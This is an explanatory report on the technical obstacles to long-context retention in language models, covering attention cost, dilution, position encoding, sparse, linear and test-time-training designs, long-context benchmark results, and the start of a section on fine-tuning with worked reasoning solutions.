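Long-context retention is one of two techniques often proposed as the next large unlock. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes a hypothetical model that holds the equivalent of months of work in its context and uses its idle time to find connections in what it has recently seen. Such a model could learn a job much as a new employee does, without any change to its parameters. Chen Zhang (2026), in *The Ultra-Long Context Paradox*, also argues that models need more than a million tokens of context. But many developers keep the input short by summarising it, retrieving only the relevant parts or dividing the work among several agents. If those workarounds are good enough, retention isn't much of a bottleneck.

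The other candidate is more training on hard reasoning. At the end of 2025, Raschka called reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards a great candidate for unlocking capabilities, and predicted that developers would extend it beyond maths and code in 2026. He expected progress in 2027 to come from continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its main training. He had not yet seen a substantial breakthrough in continual learning.

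Pachocki treats these projects as connected. In an interview The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he says that models already learn continually from what is in their context, and that the purpose of RL is to make them better at it. He also expects RL to spread to tasks that are hard to check, because they resemble long tasks. Someone with a year to solve a maths problem knows what success would look like, but it is unclear what they should do on the first day.

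There are doubts about both long-context retention and fine-tuning on hard reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* found only modest gains on ARC-AGI, its benchmark of abstract puzzles, although o1's maths scores had risen sharply. Pachocki concedes in *An Alien Mind* that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than others. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, the host recalled an earlier claim that agents were held back by lacking the "extra nines" of reliability, which is a separate problem from memory or reasoning. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that no new breakthrough of this kind is needed.

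An experiment could help show whether retention or reasoning limits a given model. Suppose a task requires the model to find the relevant facts in a long input and then reason from them. If it finds the facts half the time, and reasons correctly from them 90% of the time, it succeeds 45% of the time. Perfect retention would raise that to 90%, but perfect reasoning would raise it only to 50%.

To find out which case applies, a tester could give the model only the passages that matter and compare its score with its score on the full input. A large improvement would suggest that retention is the problem. If the score barely changed, the tester could supply part of the reasoning instead, as van Adrichem's team did with hints. If the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same input, the problem is at least partly reliability. The test is imperfect because deciding which passages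 matter is often part of the reasoning, and a person who selects them has done that part for the model.

Past trends can't replace such a test. According to Epoch AI, the longest context windows have grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, but developers were also scaling up RL during much of that period, so either could explain the growth in what models can do.

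## What makes it hard for a model to retain a very long input?

Long-context retention is the ability to find, combine and act on information anywhere in a very long input. It requires a large context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once), but a model can accept a million tokens and still miss a sentence in the middle. Retention is hard mainly because long inputs require more computation and memory, attention is spread across more tokens, tokens can be farther apart than in the training text, and suitable training text is scarce. Most remedies save computation or memory by giving up some access to the input.

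### Computation and memory

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into attention weights for mixing the values.

In full attention, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so an input ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. An input of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion.

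Computation outside attention grows only in proportion to the input's length. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with 64 heads whose queries contain 128 numbers, it takes about 140 billion operations per token. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for each earlier token, so the two are equal at around 53,000 tokens. For the last token of a million-token input, attention takes about 19 times as much computation as everything else.

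The model saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Several heads often share one set of keys and values, so suppose the example model has only 8 key-value heads per layer and uses 2 bytes per number. With one key and one value per head, each token takes up

2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

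or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens need about 330 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the parameters take up.

Each user's conversation also needs its own cache. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes memory as the usual bottleneck when a model generates text. A developer might therefore be able to offer a million-token window but not serve many users who fill it at once.

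### Dilution

Because a head's weights add up to one, every extra token competes for the same total. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is 10 higher than the others, which are all equal. Among N tokens, its weight is

e^10 / (e^10 + N − 1)

| Tokens in the input | Weight of the relevant token | Lead in score needed for a weight of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 9.2 |
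| 100,000 | 18% | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 13.8 |

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the relevant token's lead in score over the irrelevant ones has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and that ordinary training may not teach the model to widen it. In practice, the irrelevant scores also vary, and some are high by chance. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the relevant token's weight among 10,000 tokens falls from 69% to about 23%.

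Information with an attention weight of 2% is harder for later layers to pick out, though it may still be usable because the rest of the mix may largely cancel out. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't automatically help. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that a reasoning token's share of the relevant signal cannot exceed the attention that token gave to the source.

Models tend to favour the beginning and end of an input, and their attention can miss the content even when the input is short. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that, after ordinary fine-tuning, only 13.5% of the attention went to the content of the context in a 4,096-token record of an agent's work. A fine-tuning method designed to counter this tendency raised the share to 41.4%. This was a single example, and attention to the content doesn't prove that the model uses it well.

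One remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. A lead of 10 at 10,000 tokens would then become 15 at a million, and the relevant token would get 77% of the weight instead of 2%. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that the same factor can't suit every head, because heads differ in how sharply they need to focus. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. A fixed number of relevant tokens can then keep the same weight at any length if their scores stand out enough.

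### Distances the model has never seen

A plain comparison of a query and a key ignores how far apart the two tokens are. Many models add this information with rotary position encoding:

1. Split each query and key into pairs of numbers, and treat each pair as an arrow on a flat surface.
2. Rotate each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair rotates fastest, and each later pair rotates more slowly.
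3. Compare the rotated query and key. Moving both tokens 100 places along turns both sets of arrows equally, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

A query of 128 numbers has 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63. Pair i rotates by b^(−i/64) radians per token, where b is a constant called the base. With a base of 10,000, the first pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the last about every 54,000.

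Suppose a developer trains this model on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. The fast pairs go through every angle many times, but 18 of the 64 never complete a turn, and the slowest covers only 27 degrees. At a distance of 40,960 tokens, the slowest pair reaches 271 degrees. Because such combinations of angles never occurred in training, the scores can be badly wrong, and an irrelevant token might get a high score or a relevant one a low score.

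Dividing every position by 10 would bring the angles back into the range covered in training, but would also make neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Raising the base is gentler. Going from 10,000 to about 104,000 slows the last pair by a factor of ten and leaves the first unchanged. Some pairs in between still reach angles outside the training range, so developers usually then continue training on longer texts.

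This approach keeps every key and value and gives up only some precision about position. It still needs the compute and memory of full attention. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) show how well continued training can work. They pretrained models on inputs of 8,000 tokens, then fine-tuned them on books at lengths of up to 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the version with full attention found a hidden pass key 99% of the time, a hidden number 86% of the time and a long random identifier 64% of the time.

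Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model that avoids unfamiliar rotations. Five of every six layers use rotary encoding but attend only to the latest 512 tokens. The sixth attends to the whole input without position encoding, which the developers found worked about as well as rotary encoding in those layers. The design also saves memory, because only 13 of the 78 layers keep the whole input. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for 256,000 tokens takes about 14 GB instead of 82 GB.

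### Too little text that needs a long memory

Long training texts are scarce, especially good ones. Tandon and colleagues used books for the later stage because most documents over 128,000 tokens in their web dataset were low quality. DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and technical reports for its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek also increased the length of its training sequences in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million.

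Even in a good book, the last few pages are usually enough to predict the next word. The exceptions are too rare to affect the average loss much, as are the answers to arithmetic problems. If one token in 10,000 depends on something more than 100,000 tokens back, and perfect retention lowers the loss on that token by 3, the average falls by only 0.0003. Pretraining therefore provides little training signal for long-range retention.

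### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, the model uses only some of the earlier tokens at each step. In the system described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token for relevance, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. That is 1.6% of a 128,000-token input.

The model keeps all the keys and values, so it can ignore a token at one step and use it at the next. Selection also reduces dilution, because only 2,048 tokens share the attention weight, however long the full input is. A token whose attention score is 10 higher than the others' gets 91% of that weight, but it gets none if the indexer doesn't select it.

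DeepSeek started from an existing model with full attention. It first trained the indexer to imitate the model's attention pattern, then trained the whole system on another 944 billion tokens. On an independent test of reasoning over long documents, an experimental version with sparse attention scored four points higher than its predecessor. The extra training may explain the gain, but sparse attention did no obvious harm.

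The indexer still has to compare every pair of tokens. Each comparison takes little computation, but *IndexCache* (2026) notes that together they become a significant part of the computation attention requires in long inputs. The cache doesn't shrink, because the indexer might select any token later.

DeepSeek-V4 therefore compresses the cache as well. Most of its layers alternate between two methods:

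- In one kind of layer, the model merges the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one, then selects the most relevant of these. The larger version selects 1,024.
- In the other kind, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. For a million tokens, there are about 7,800.

Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, the larger model uses 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. DeepSeek estimates that the cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a common design with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At that ratio, the 330 GB in the earlier example would shrink to about 7 GB.

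Compression loses detail, because an entry that stands for 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, can't preserve every name and number in it. The model can recover some of this detail from the layers with lighter compression. Before any fine-tuning, V4's smaller version scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a long-document test, compared with 40.2 for the larger V3.2. But DeepSeek had also improved the training data, so the new attention may not be the cause of the higher score.

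### Layers with a fixed-size memory

A recurrent or linear-attention layer doesn't store a key and value for every token. It keeps a table of fixed size and updates it as it reads, so its memory use doesn't grow with the input. Kimi Delta Attention, developed by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent version. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives its update rule, which in simplified notation is

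new W = W D + β (v − W D k) kᵀ

W is the table, and k and v are the new token's key and value. D makes the old contents fade, at a different rate for each part of the key. W D k is the value that the faded table returns for the new key. The layer compares this value with the correct value v and writes a correction to the table, scaled by β. If they match, the layer adds nothing.

This saves a lot of memory but limits how much the table can store. A table of 128 by 128 numbers can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 128 unrelated keys. Beyond that, new information interferes with the old. Developers therefore usually mix these layers with some full-attention layers.

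In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the best-documented mixture of linear and full attention against full attention alone. Their model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. SGLang's *Kimi Linear* gives the ratio as three linear layers to one full layer. With the same training recipe, the mixture beat full attention on every task the team evaluated. It also reduced the cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

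*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) lists models from other developers that go further, with five or seven low-memory layers for each full-attention layer. In the 330 GB example, ratios of 3:1, 5:1 and 7:1 would leave caches of about 82, 55 and 41 GB. But *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding* found that, with long inputs, the few remaining full-attention layers still account for most of the time spent generating each token.

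### Updating the weights while reading

A model can also store what it reads in its own parameters. In test-time training, it continues to learn from the input after its developers have finished training it. The version that Tandon and colleagues built, TTT-E2E, works as follows:

1. Read the next 1,000 tokens, using attention only over the latest 8,000.
2. Measure how well the model predicted those tokens.
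3. Adjust some of the parameters in the last quarter of the layers to improve the predictions.
4. Move on to the next 1,000 tokens with the updated parameters.

During the original training, the team optimised the starting parameters so that the model would predict well after such updates. The team also kept part of each updated layer fixed to protect what the model had learned in pretraining.

The time per token doesn't grow with the input, and at 128,000 tokens TTT-E2E was 2.7 times as fast as full attention. It also had a lower average loss on books. Judged by loss alone, it would seem to retain long inputs at least as well as full attention does. The pass-key test gave a very different result:

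| Pass keys found, by input length | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Five window layers for each full layer | 100% | 93% | 88% | 69% | 21% |
| Window layers only | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) and window layers | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
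| Share of the input inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The last row is 8,000 divided by the length. TTT-E2E found pass keys about as often as they would fall inside its attention window by chance. It seems to have learned things from the earlier text that help with prediction, such as the subject and style, but almost none of the exact details. The recurrent model did no better, though it used a close relative of Kimi Delta Attention.

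This suggests that the full-attention layers in Kimi Linear do much of the exact recall. But these layers don't guarantee good recall, since the model with one full-attention layer in six found only 21% of the keys at 128,000 tokens. Tandon's models had at most 3 billion parameters and little training on long texts, so larger models may do better. Still, the results show that a model with a lower loss can retain far less of a long input.

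### Leaving the text outside the model

The last approach keeps the full text outside the network and lets the model look things up. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a programming environment. At first the model sees only basic facts, such as the text's length and its opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces, along with questions, to other copies of a model. Only short extracts from the results enter the main model's context.

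The team tested this recursive method with GPT-5, whose context window was 272,000 tokens. In one task, the model had to answer questions from 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. Another task had only 32,000 tokens of input, but the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries in a list, and a list of 1,000 entries has almost 500,000 pairs.

| Score with GPT-5 | 1,000 documents | Pairs of entries |
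|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the context | 0 (too long) | 0.1 |
| Summarising whenever the context fills up | 70.5 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method | 91.3 | 58.0 |

An ordinary coding agent with access to a file was slightly better than the recursive method at finding facts in the documents. The recursive method did better when the model had to process the whole input systematically. GPT-5 failed at that even though the text fit easily into its context window, so a larger window wouldn't have helped.

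The comparison with summarising is somewhat unfair, because the team saved money by using the much weaker GPT-5-nano for the summaries. The recursive method also depends on the model's programming skill. With Qwen3-Coder, which made more coding errors, the scores were 44.7 and 23.1. With GPT-5, the method cost an average of $0.99 per question on the documents, though a few runs cost far more than the rest. Having the smaller GPT-5-mini read everything once would cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 per question.

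Some of the skill is easy to teach. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of the method, taken from unrelated tasks, improved its scores by a median of 28%. That is so little training that the model probably already had most of the necessary abilities.

The stored text remains complete, but the model has to search it for the right information. It could easily miss a connection between two distant passages if nothing prompted it to compare them.

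Notes and summaries take less work but permanently discard text. Whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later, and each further round of summarising can lose more of them. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

How much this matters depends on the task. Kimi (2026) reports that its K3 model scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, with a million-token window and no summarising. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports a score of 91.2 with summarising once the context reached 300,000 tokens. Most pages a model opens during such a search are useless, so it can safely discard them, whereas almost every entry mattered in the task about pairs.

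## How well do models use long inputs today, and what would full retention allow?

By late 2026, the best models could find almost any passage in a million-token input, but they were less reliable when an answer depended on many parts of the input. A model can score 96% on one long-context test and 45% on another at the same length, so a score means little unless you know what the test requires.

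### From one planted sentence to a long graph

In the simplest tests, a model must answer a question about one sentence, often called a needle, hidden in a long unrelated text. The pass keys in Tandon's experiments were needles. In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* reported that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and often missed it in between. Models then had much smaller context windows, and the leading models have since largely overcome the problem on simple searches.

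MRCR tests whether a model can pick out one passage from several similar ones. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce a particular response, such as the fifth poem. The usual version has eight such passages, so a model that found all eight but picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

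NoLiMa removes the words that the question and the needle normally share. For example, if the text says that Marta lives beside the Louvre and the question asks which character has been to Paris, the model has to connect the two by knowing that the Louvre is in Paris. Without shared words, the needle's attention score is probably only slightly higher than those of the surrounding sentences, so the attention it receives is diluted sooner as the input grows.

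GraphWalks fills the input with a list of links between made-up nodes. In the easier version, called Parents, the model lists every node that links directly to a given one. In the harder version, BFS (breadth-first search), the model starts from one node and lists all the nodes a certain number of links away. It must find each set of nodes before the next, so missing one link can make it miss all the nodes beyond that link. The score, F1, gives partial credit, so if there are ten nodes to find and a model lists ten but only eight are right, it gets 80%.

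The software vendor CodingFleet lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several of these tests with a million tokens of input:

| Test at a million tokens | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| One needle | 96% |
| Eight needles | 74% |
| MRCR, eight near-identical passages | 74% |
| GraphWalks, Parents | 58.5% |
| GraphWalks, BFS | 45.4% |

Other tests are closer to real work. In Vending-Bench, a model makes many small decisions to run a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI notes that models sometimes go off course and lose a lot of money well before their context windows are full.

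### The window and the usable length

Developers can widen a context window quite cheaply. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, studied versions of Llama 2 whose windows had grown from 4,000 tokens to as many as 128,000. The longest extension took 3.4 billion tokens of further training, less than 0.2% of the original amount. They tested each version on RULER, a set of 13 artificial search tasks. These are some of the results for the model with 13 billion parameters:

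| Window | 4,000-token input | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 87% | 63% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 32,000 | 85% | 73% | 62% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| 64,000 | 86% | 73% | 61% | 51% | 28% | 0% |
| 128,000 | 82% | 68% | 59% | 48% | 45% | 16% |

Every version accepted inputs up to its limit but did badly on the longest ones. At 64,000 tokens, the version with that limit scored 28%, while the one with twice the limit scored 45%. This is probably because a training text contains few pairs of tokens separated by nearly its full length. A text of 64,000 tokens has only one pair that is 63,999 apart, but 32,000 pairs that are 32,000 apart. So someone who needs to use 64,000 tokens would do better with a model that accepts considerably more.

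Commercial models have shown the same weakness. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model* reports 2025 results on Fiction.Live, a test of understanding intricate stories. OpenAI's o3, which had a 200,000-token window, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 128,000 tokens, but its performance dropped sharply at 192,000. Meta advertised a window of up to ten million tokens for Llama 4, but the model ignored too much of a long input to be useful for complex tasks.

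### Scores in 2026

MRCR is the best test for following recent progress because several developers report it. The scores below are for the eight-passage version with inputs of a million tokens, except for the last two models, whose inputs were between 512,000 and a million tokens. The scores come from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, CodingFleet and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

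| Model | MRCR near a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better than picking one of the eight passages at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro was competitive on shorter inputs, scoring 84.9% between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, so its low score on longer inputs is due to the length and not the task. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%.

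The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long context. That seems right for retrieval, but on GraphWalks GPT-6 Astra scored only 71.8%, compared with 96.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported these scores when Google announced Carbon in October. The article also gives 84.2% for a "Gemini 4 Astra", presumably a misprint for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released two weeks earlier. Developers choose which tests to publish, and this one favoured Google.

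Models still score lower on GraphWalks when the input is longer. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's June system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1% on the BFS version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9% to 68.1%. Both models' shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled as the input grew fourfold. On the Parents version, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5% at a million tokens, which suggests that it could read the list of links well but had trouble following several in a row.

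An independent score is consistent with this. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Opper, a company that resells access to models, lists 81% for long-context reasoning, well below the model's MRCR results.

Context windows have hardly grown since 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted a million tokens. Anthropic's newest model has the same limit, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's has a window of 1.05 million tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Developers have instead mostly improved how well models use a million tokens.

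### Finding facts and combining them

The gap between MRCR and GraphWalks could arise because models miss some of the links or follow them incorrectly. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) tried to separate these two failures by asking small open models to work out a password from documents about fictional people and organisations.

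In the easy version, the documents stated the parts of the password together, such as a founder's name and the founding year. In the hard version, the model had to identify family details as relevant, find a relative's name in one place and a birth year in another, and join them. Each model had to guess 15 passwords of each kind, with up to 50 guesses for each. Steele and Katz also split the hard version among three copies of the model. One extracted facts, one proposed how they fitted together, and one guessed the password. For three of the four models, they measured the share of relevant names and facts that the model extracted.

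| Model | Easy version | Hard version | Hard version, three copies | Relevant facts extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 87% | 33% | 80% | 92% |
| Mixtral, 12 billion active | 87% | 40% | 53% | 89% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 60% | 7% | 20% | 82% |

They conclude that the models could find the facts but had trouble combining them. This is convincing for Llama 2. If a password takes two to four facts, and the model finds each one 82% of the time independently of the others, it would have all the facts it needed in 45% to 67% of cases, but it solved only 20%.

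For Llama 3, the same calculation gives 73% to 85%, and the three copies solved 80%. Missing facts could therefore explain nearly all of their failures. A single copy solved only 33%, so splitting the work seems to have removed most of the difficulty in combining facts. But the three copies also got feedback on failed guesses, which may have helped just as much. With 15 passwords per condition, small differences such as Mixtral's improvement from six successes to eight could easily be luck.

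The experiment shows that finding facts and combining them can fail separately, and that even a high extraction rate is too low when a task needs several facts. It doesn't show whether finding or combining facts is what limits a model like GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable than any of these models.

### Gradual growth and sudden drops

Montgomery and colleagues asked whether a scaling law could include the length of the input. They tested their twelve versions of Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 65,500 problems in arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. The problems were short, so the team filled the context with up to 511 solved examples. They fitted this formula:

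score = [1 − e^(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − e^(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × penalty

C is training compute, n is the number of input tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first factor rises towards 1 with more compute, and the second does so with more context. The penalty is close to 1 while the input fits in the window and close to 0 beyond it.

Because the formula multiplies the factors, context can't make up for a weak model. With the constants for arithmetic, the first factor is about 13% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 16% for 13 billion and 23% for 70 billion. The formula implies that no number of solved examples would lift the smallest model above about 13%.

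The fit was close, with average errors of 1.0 percentage point on arithmetic, 3.7 on common sense and 0.7 on translation. When the team fitted the formula only to inputs of up to 10,000 tokens and used it to predict results on longer ones, the errors were 1.7, 6.7 and 0.6 points. Most of the benefit came from the first few examples, though arithmetic kept improving for longer.

Forecasts for other models were less accurate. Of 15 forecasts for five models not used in the fit, 13 were within 7 points, but one was 26 points too low. The largest of the five models had only about 80 times the compute of the smallest, although the paper describes these tests as spanning three orders of magnitude in compute.

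So the score rises smoothly with more useful context until the input no longer fits, and then it collapses. This doesn't settle whether retention grows smoothly as models get larger, because the formula is smooth by construction and the team fitted it to only two amounts of pretraining compute. The formula also has no term for distraction, so it predicts that a longer input never hurts while it fits, whereas the same models' RULER scores fell steadily with length.

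Steele and Katz compared how well two curves fit results on finding and combining. An ordinary power law fit the easy passwords better, while an S-shaped curve, which allows for a threshold, fit the hard ones better. But they had only four models and one result from the literature, far too few to tell the curves apart.

Retention has changed in jumps across released models. OpenAI's MRCR score near a million tokens doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, stayed flat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and then rose by more than 22 points with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's score fell by more than half between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A gradual effect of model size is unlikely to produce this pattern, so choices about data and training probably matter more. Forecasters could not have predicted these scores from training compute alone.

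### Months of work in 40 million tokens

To learn a job from its context alone, a model would need room for a lot of experience. Epoch AI estimates that about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work, if text and audio are enough to represent it. The estimate starts from what a person takes in and thinks in a day:

1. The person reads 30,000 tokens, about three research papers.
2. They think for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. That makes 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens.
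3. The total is about 90,000 tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.
4. Over twelve months of 30 days, this comes to roughly 35 million tokens.

The calculation thus covers a whole year, including weekends. A year of 250 working days would take 25 million tokens, so 40 million would last about 19 months. A window of a million tokens would hold two weeks of work.

The estimate depends heavily on assuming that text is enough. Epoch AI also considers recording a computer screen twice a second at 250 tokens per image, which fills a million tokens in about half an hour. A working year of eight-hour days would then take 3.6 billion tokens, about 144 times as many as the text version. Ten billion tokens would hold almost three working years, or about eight months of continuous recording.

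Two thirds of the daily total consists of thoughts, which no employer can record. An AI model's chain of thought is easier to record because it is already text. But a model writes much faster than a person thinks. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens a second. At that speed, the model produces a person's daily 60,000 tokens of thought in about ten minutes. Running continuously, it would fill a 40-million-token window, which could hold a year of a human's work, in four and a half days.

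Cost is another obstacle. OpenAI charges double for inputs of more than 272,000 tokens, according to TrustList. If the same rates applied to an input of 40 million tokens, caching it for half an hour would cost $800, and each request that used it would cost $32. An agent that made 100 requests in that time would cost $4,000 in total. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind decided not to release a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of high costs.

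### The objection from tacit skill

A more basic objection is that employees never put much of what they learn into words. An experienced editor can tell that a paragraph is wrong before they can say why. A model that keeps only written notes would lose that kind of knowledge, no matter how long its memory is.

Epoch AI accepts part of this objection and offers three replies. First, a model with a much larger window could keep the original experience instead of a compressed summary. Second, it could store images and sound as tokens. Third, developers could train a KV cache directly, so that the stored keys and values hold knowledge that no sentence expresses. The third reply is inconsistent with the idea that reading alone is enough, because producing such a cache is a form of training.

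Some evidence suggests that models improve from their own experience. When Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, access to its own saved notes improved its performance three times as much as it did for Opus 4.8. Without the scores, it's hard to say how much either model learned. OpenAI has added a similar feature to its coding tool, Codex, where GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when a context window fills up and search earlier windows for details the notes left out, such as why an attempted fix failed.

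ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning more directly. A model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

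The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so the 37-point gain came from how the software handled its context. Willison notes that the software also condensed long conversations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. Either way, a model that loses its earlier reasoning can appear much less able to learn than it is. The games are small, however, and their rules can be put into words, so success on them doesn't show that a model could learn an editor's judgement.

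### Learning from context and learning by changing weights

A model can learn from a single example in its context, whereas training usually needs many more. Context is therefore the better place for facts about a project, a user's preferences or a recent mistake. Context also preserves exact details, which Tandon's model mostly lost when it stored what it read in its weights.

Mistakes in the context are, in principle, easier to undo than mistakes in a network's weights. Someone can delete a wrong note, but it is hard to remove one lesson from the weights, and new training can damage older abilities. However, Epoch AI observes that models often give too much importance to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so users start a new chat. This also discards the useful lessons from the old one.

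Changing the weights suits skills that take a lot of practice better than keeping examples in context does. A person can learn the rules of chess in ten minutes but needs thousands of games to play well, and a record of those games isn't the skill itself. A model with the games in its context has to work out what they imply each time it makes a move, while a model trained on them can use the skill without rereading them. Montgomery's results are consistent with this, since solved examples helped only up to a limit that depended on pretraining compute, though the models were small ones from 2023.

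Long context would also not remove the need for training. Epoch AI expects developers to use more RL to keep models coherent over very long inputs. That training would have to include long tasks, and experiments that take weeks slow down research. If the training worked, a developer could train a model once to learn from experience, and each copy could then learn its own job from its context. The best current models can do this for a small game, but nobody has yet shown it for months of work.

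## What does fine-tuning on hard reasoning teach a model?

Developers can give a model practice at solving hard problems by fine-tuning it on worked solutions. In 2025, two research teams found that about a thousand solutions, or even fewer, could turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoner. Others argued that models trained this way mostly memorise. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the solutions, the length of training and the starting model.

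### From a problem to a training example

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect problems with answers that someone can check, and discard those that are too easy.
2. Obtain worked solutions from people or from a stronger model, called the teacher.
3. Keep only the solutions that reach the right answer.
4. Train the model, called the student, to predict each token of the solution.

Training on another model's output is called distillation. A model can also train on its own output. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes solutions and then trains on the correct ones.

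Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, write the training objective as

loss = −E [ Σ log P(Yₜ | X, Y₁ … Yₜ₋₁) ]

X is the problem, Y is the solution and Yₜ is its t-th token. P is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the problem and the solution so far. The sum runs over the solution's tokens, and E averages over the training examples. This is essentially the pretraining loss applied to chosen text, except that the problem's tokens don't count toward the loss.

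The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose the teacher writes "Wait" before checking a step, and the student gives that token a probability of 1%. The token adds 4.6 to the loss, as much as 44 tokens that the student gives 90% each. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher does something the student was unlikely to do. But the student only continues the teacher's text, so it learns to recover from the teacher's mistakes rather than its own, whereas in RL it trains on its own attempts.

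### A thousand solutions

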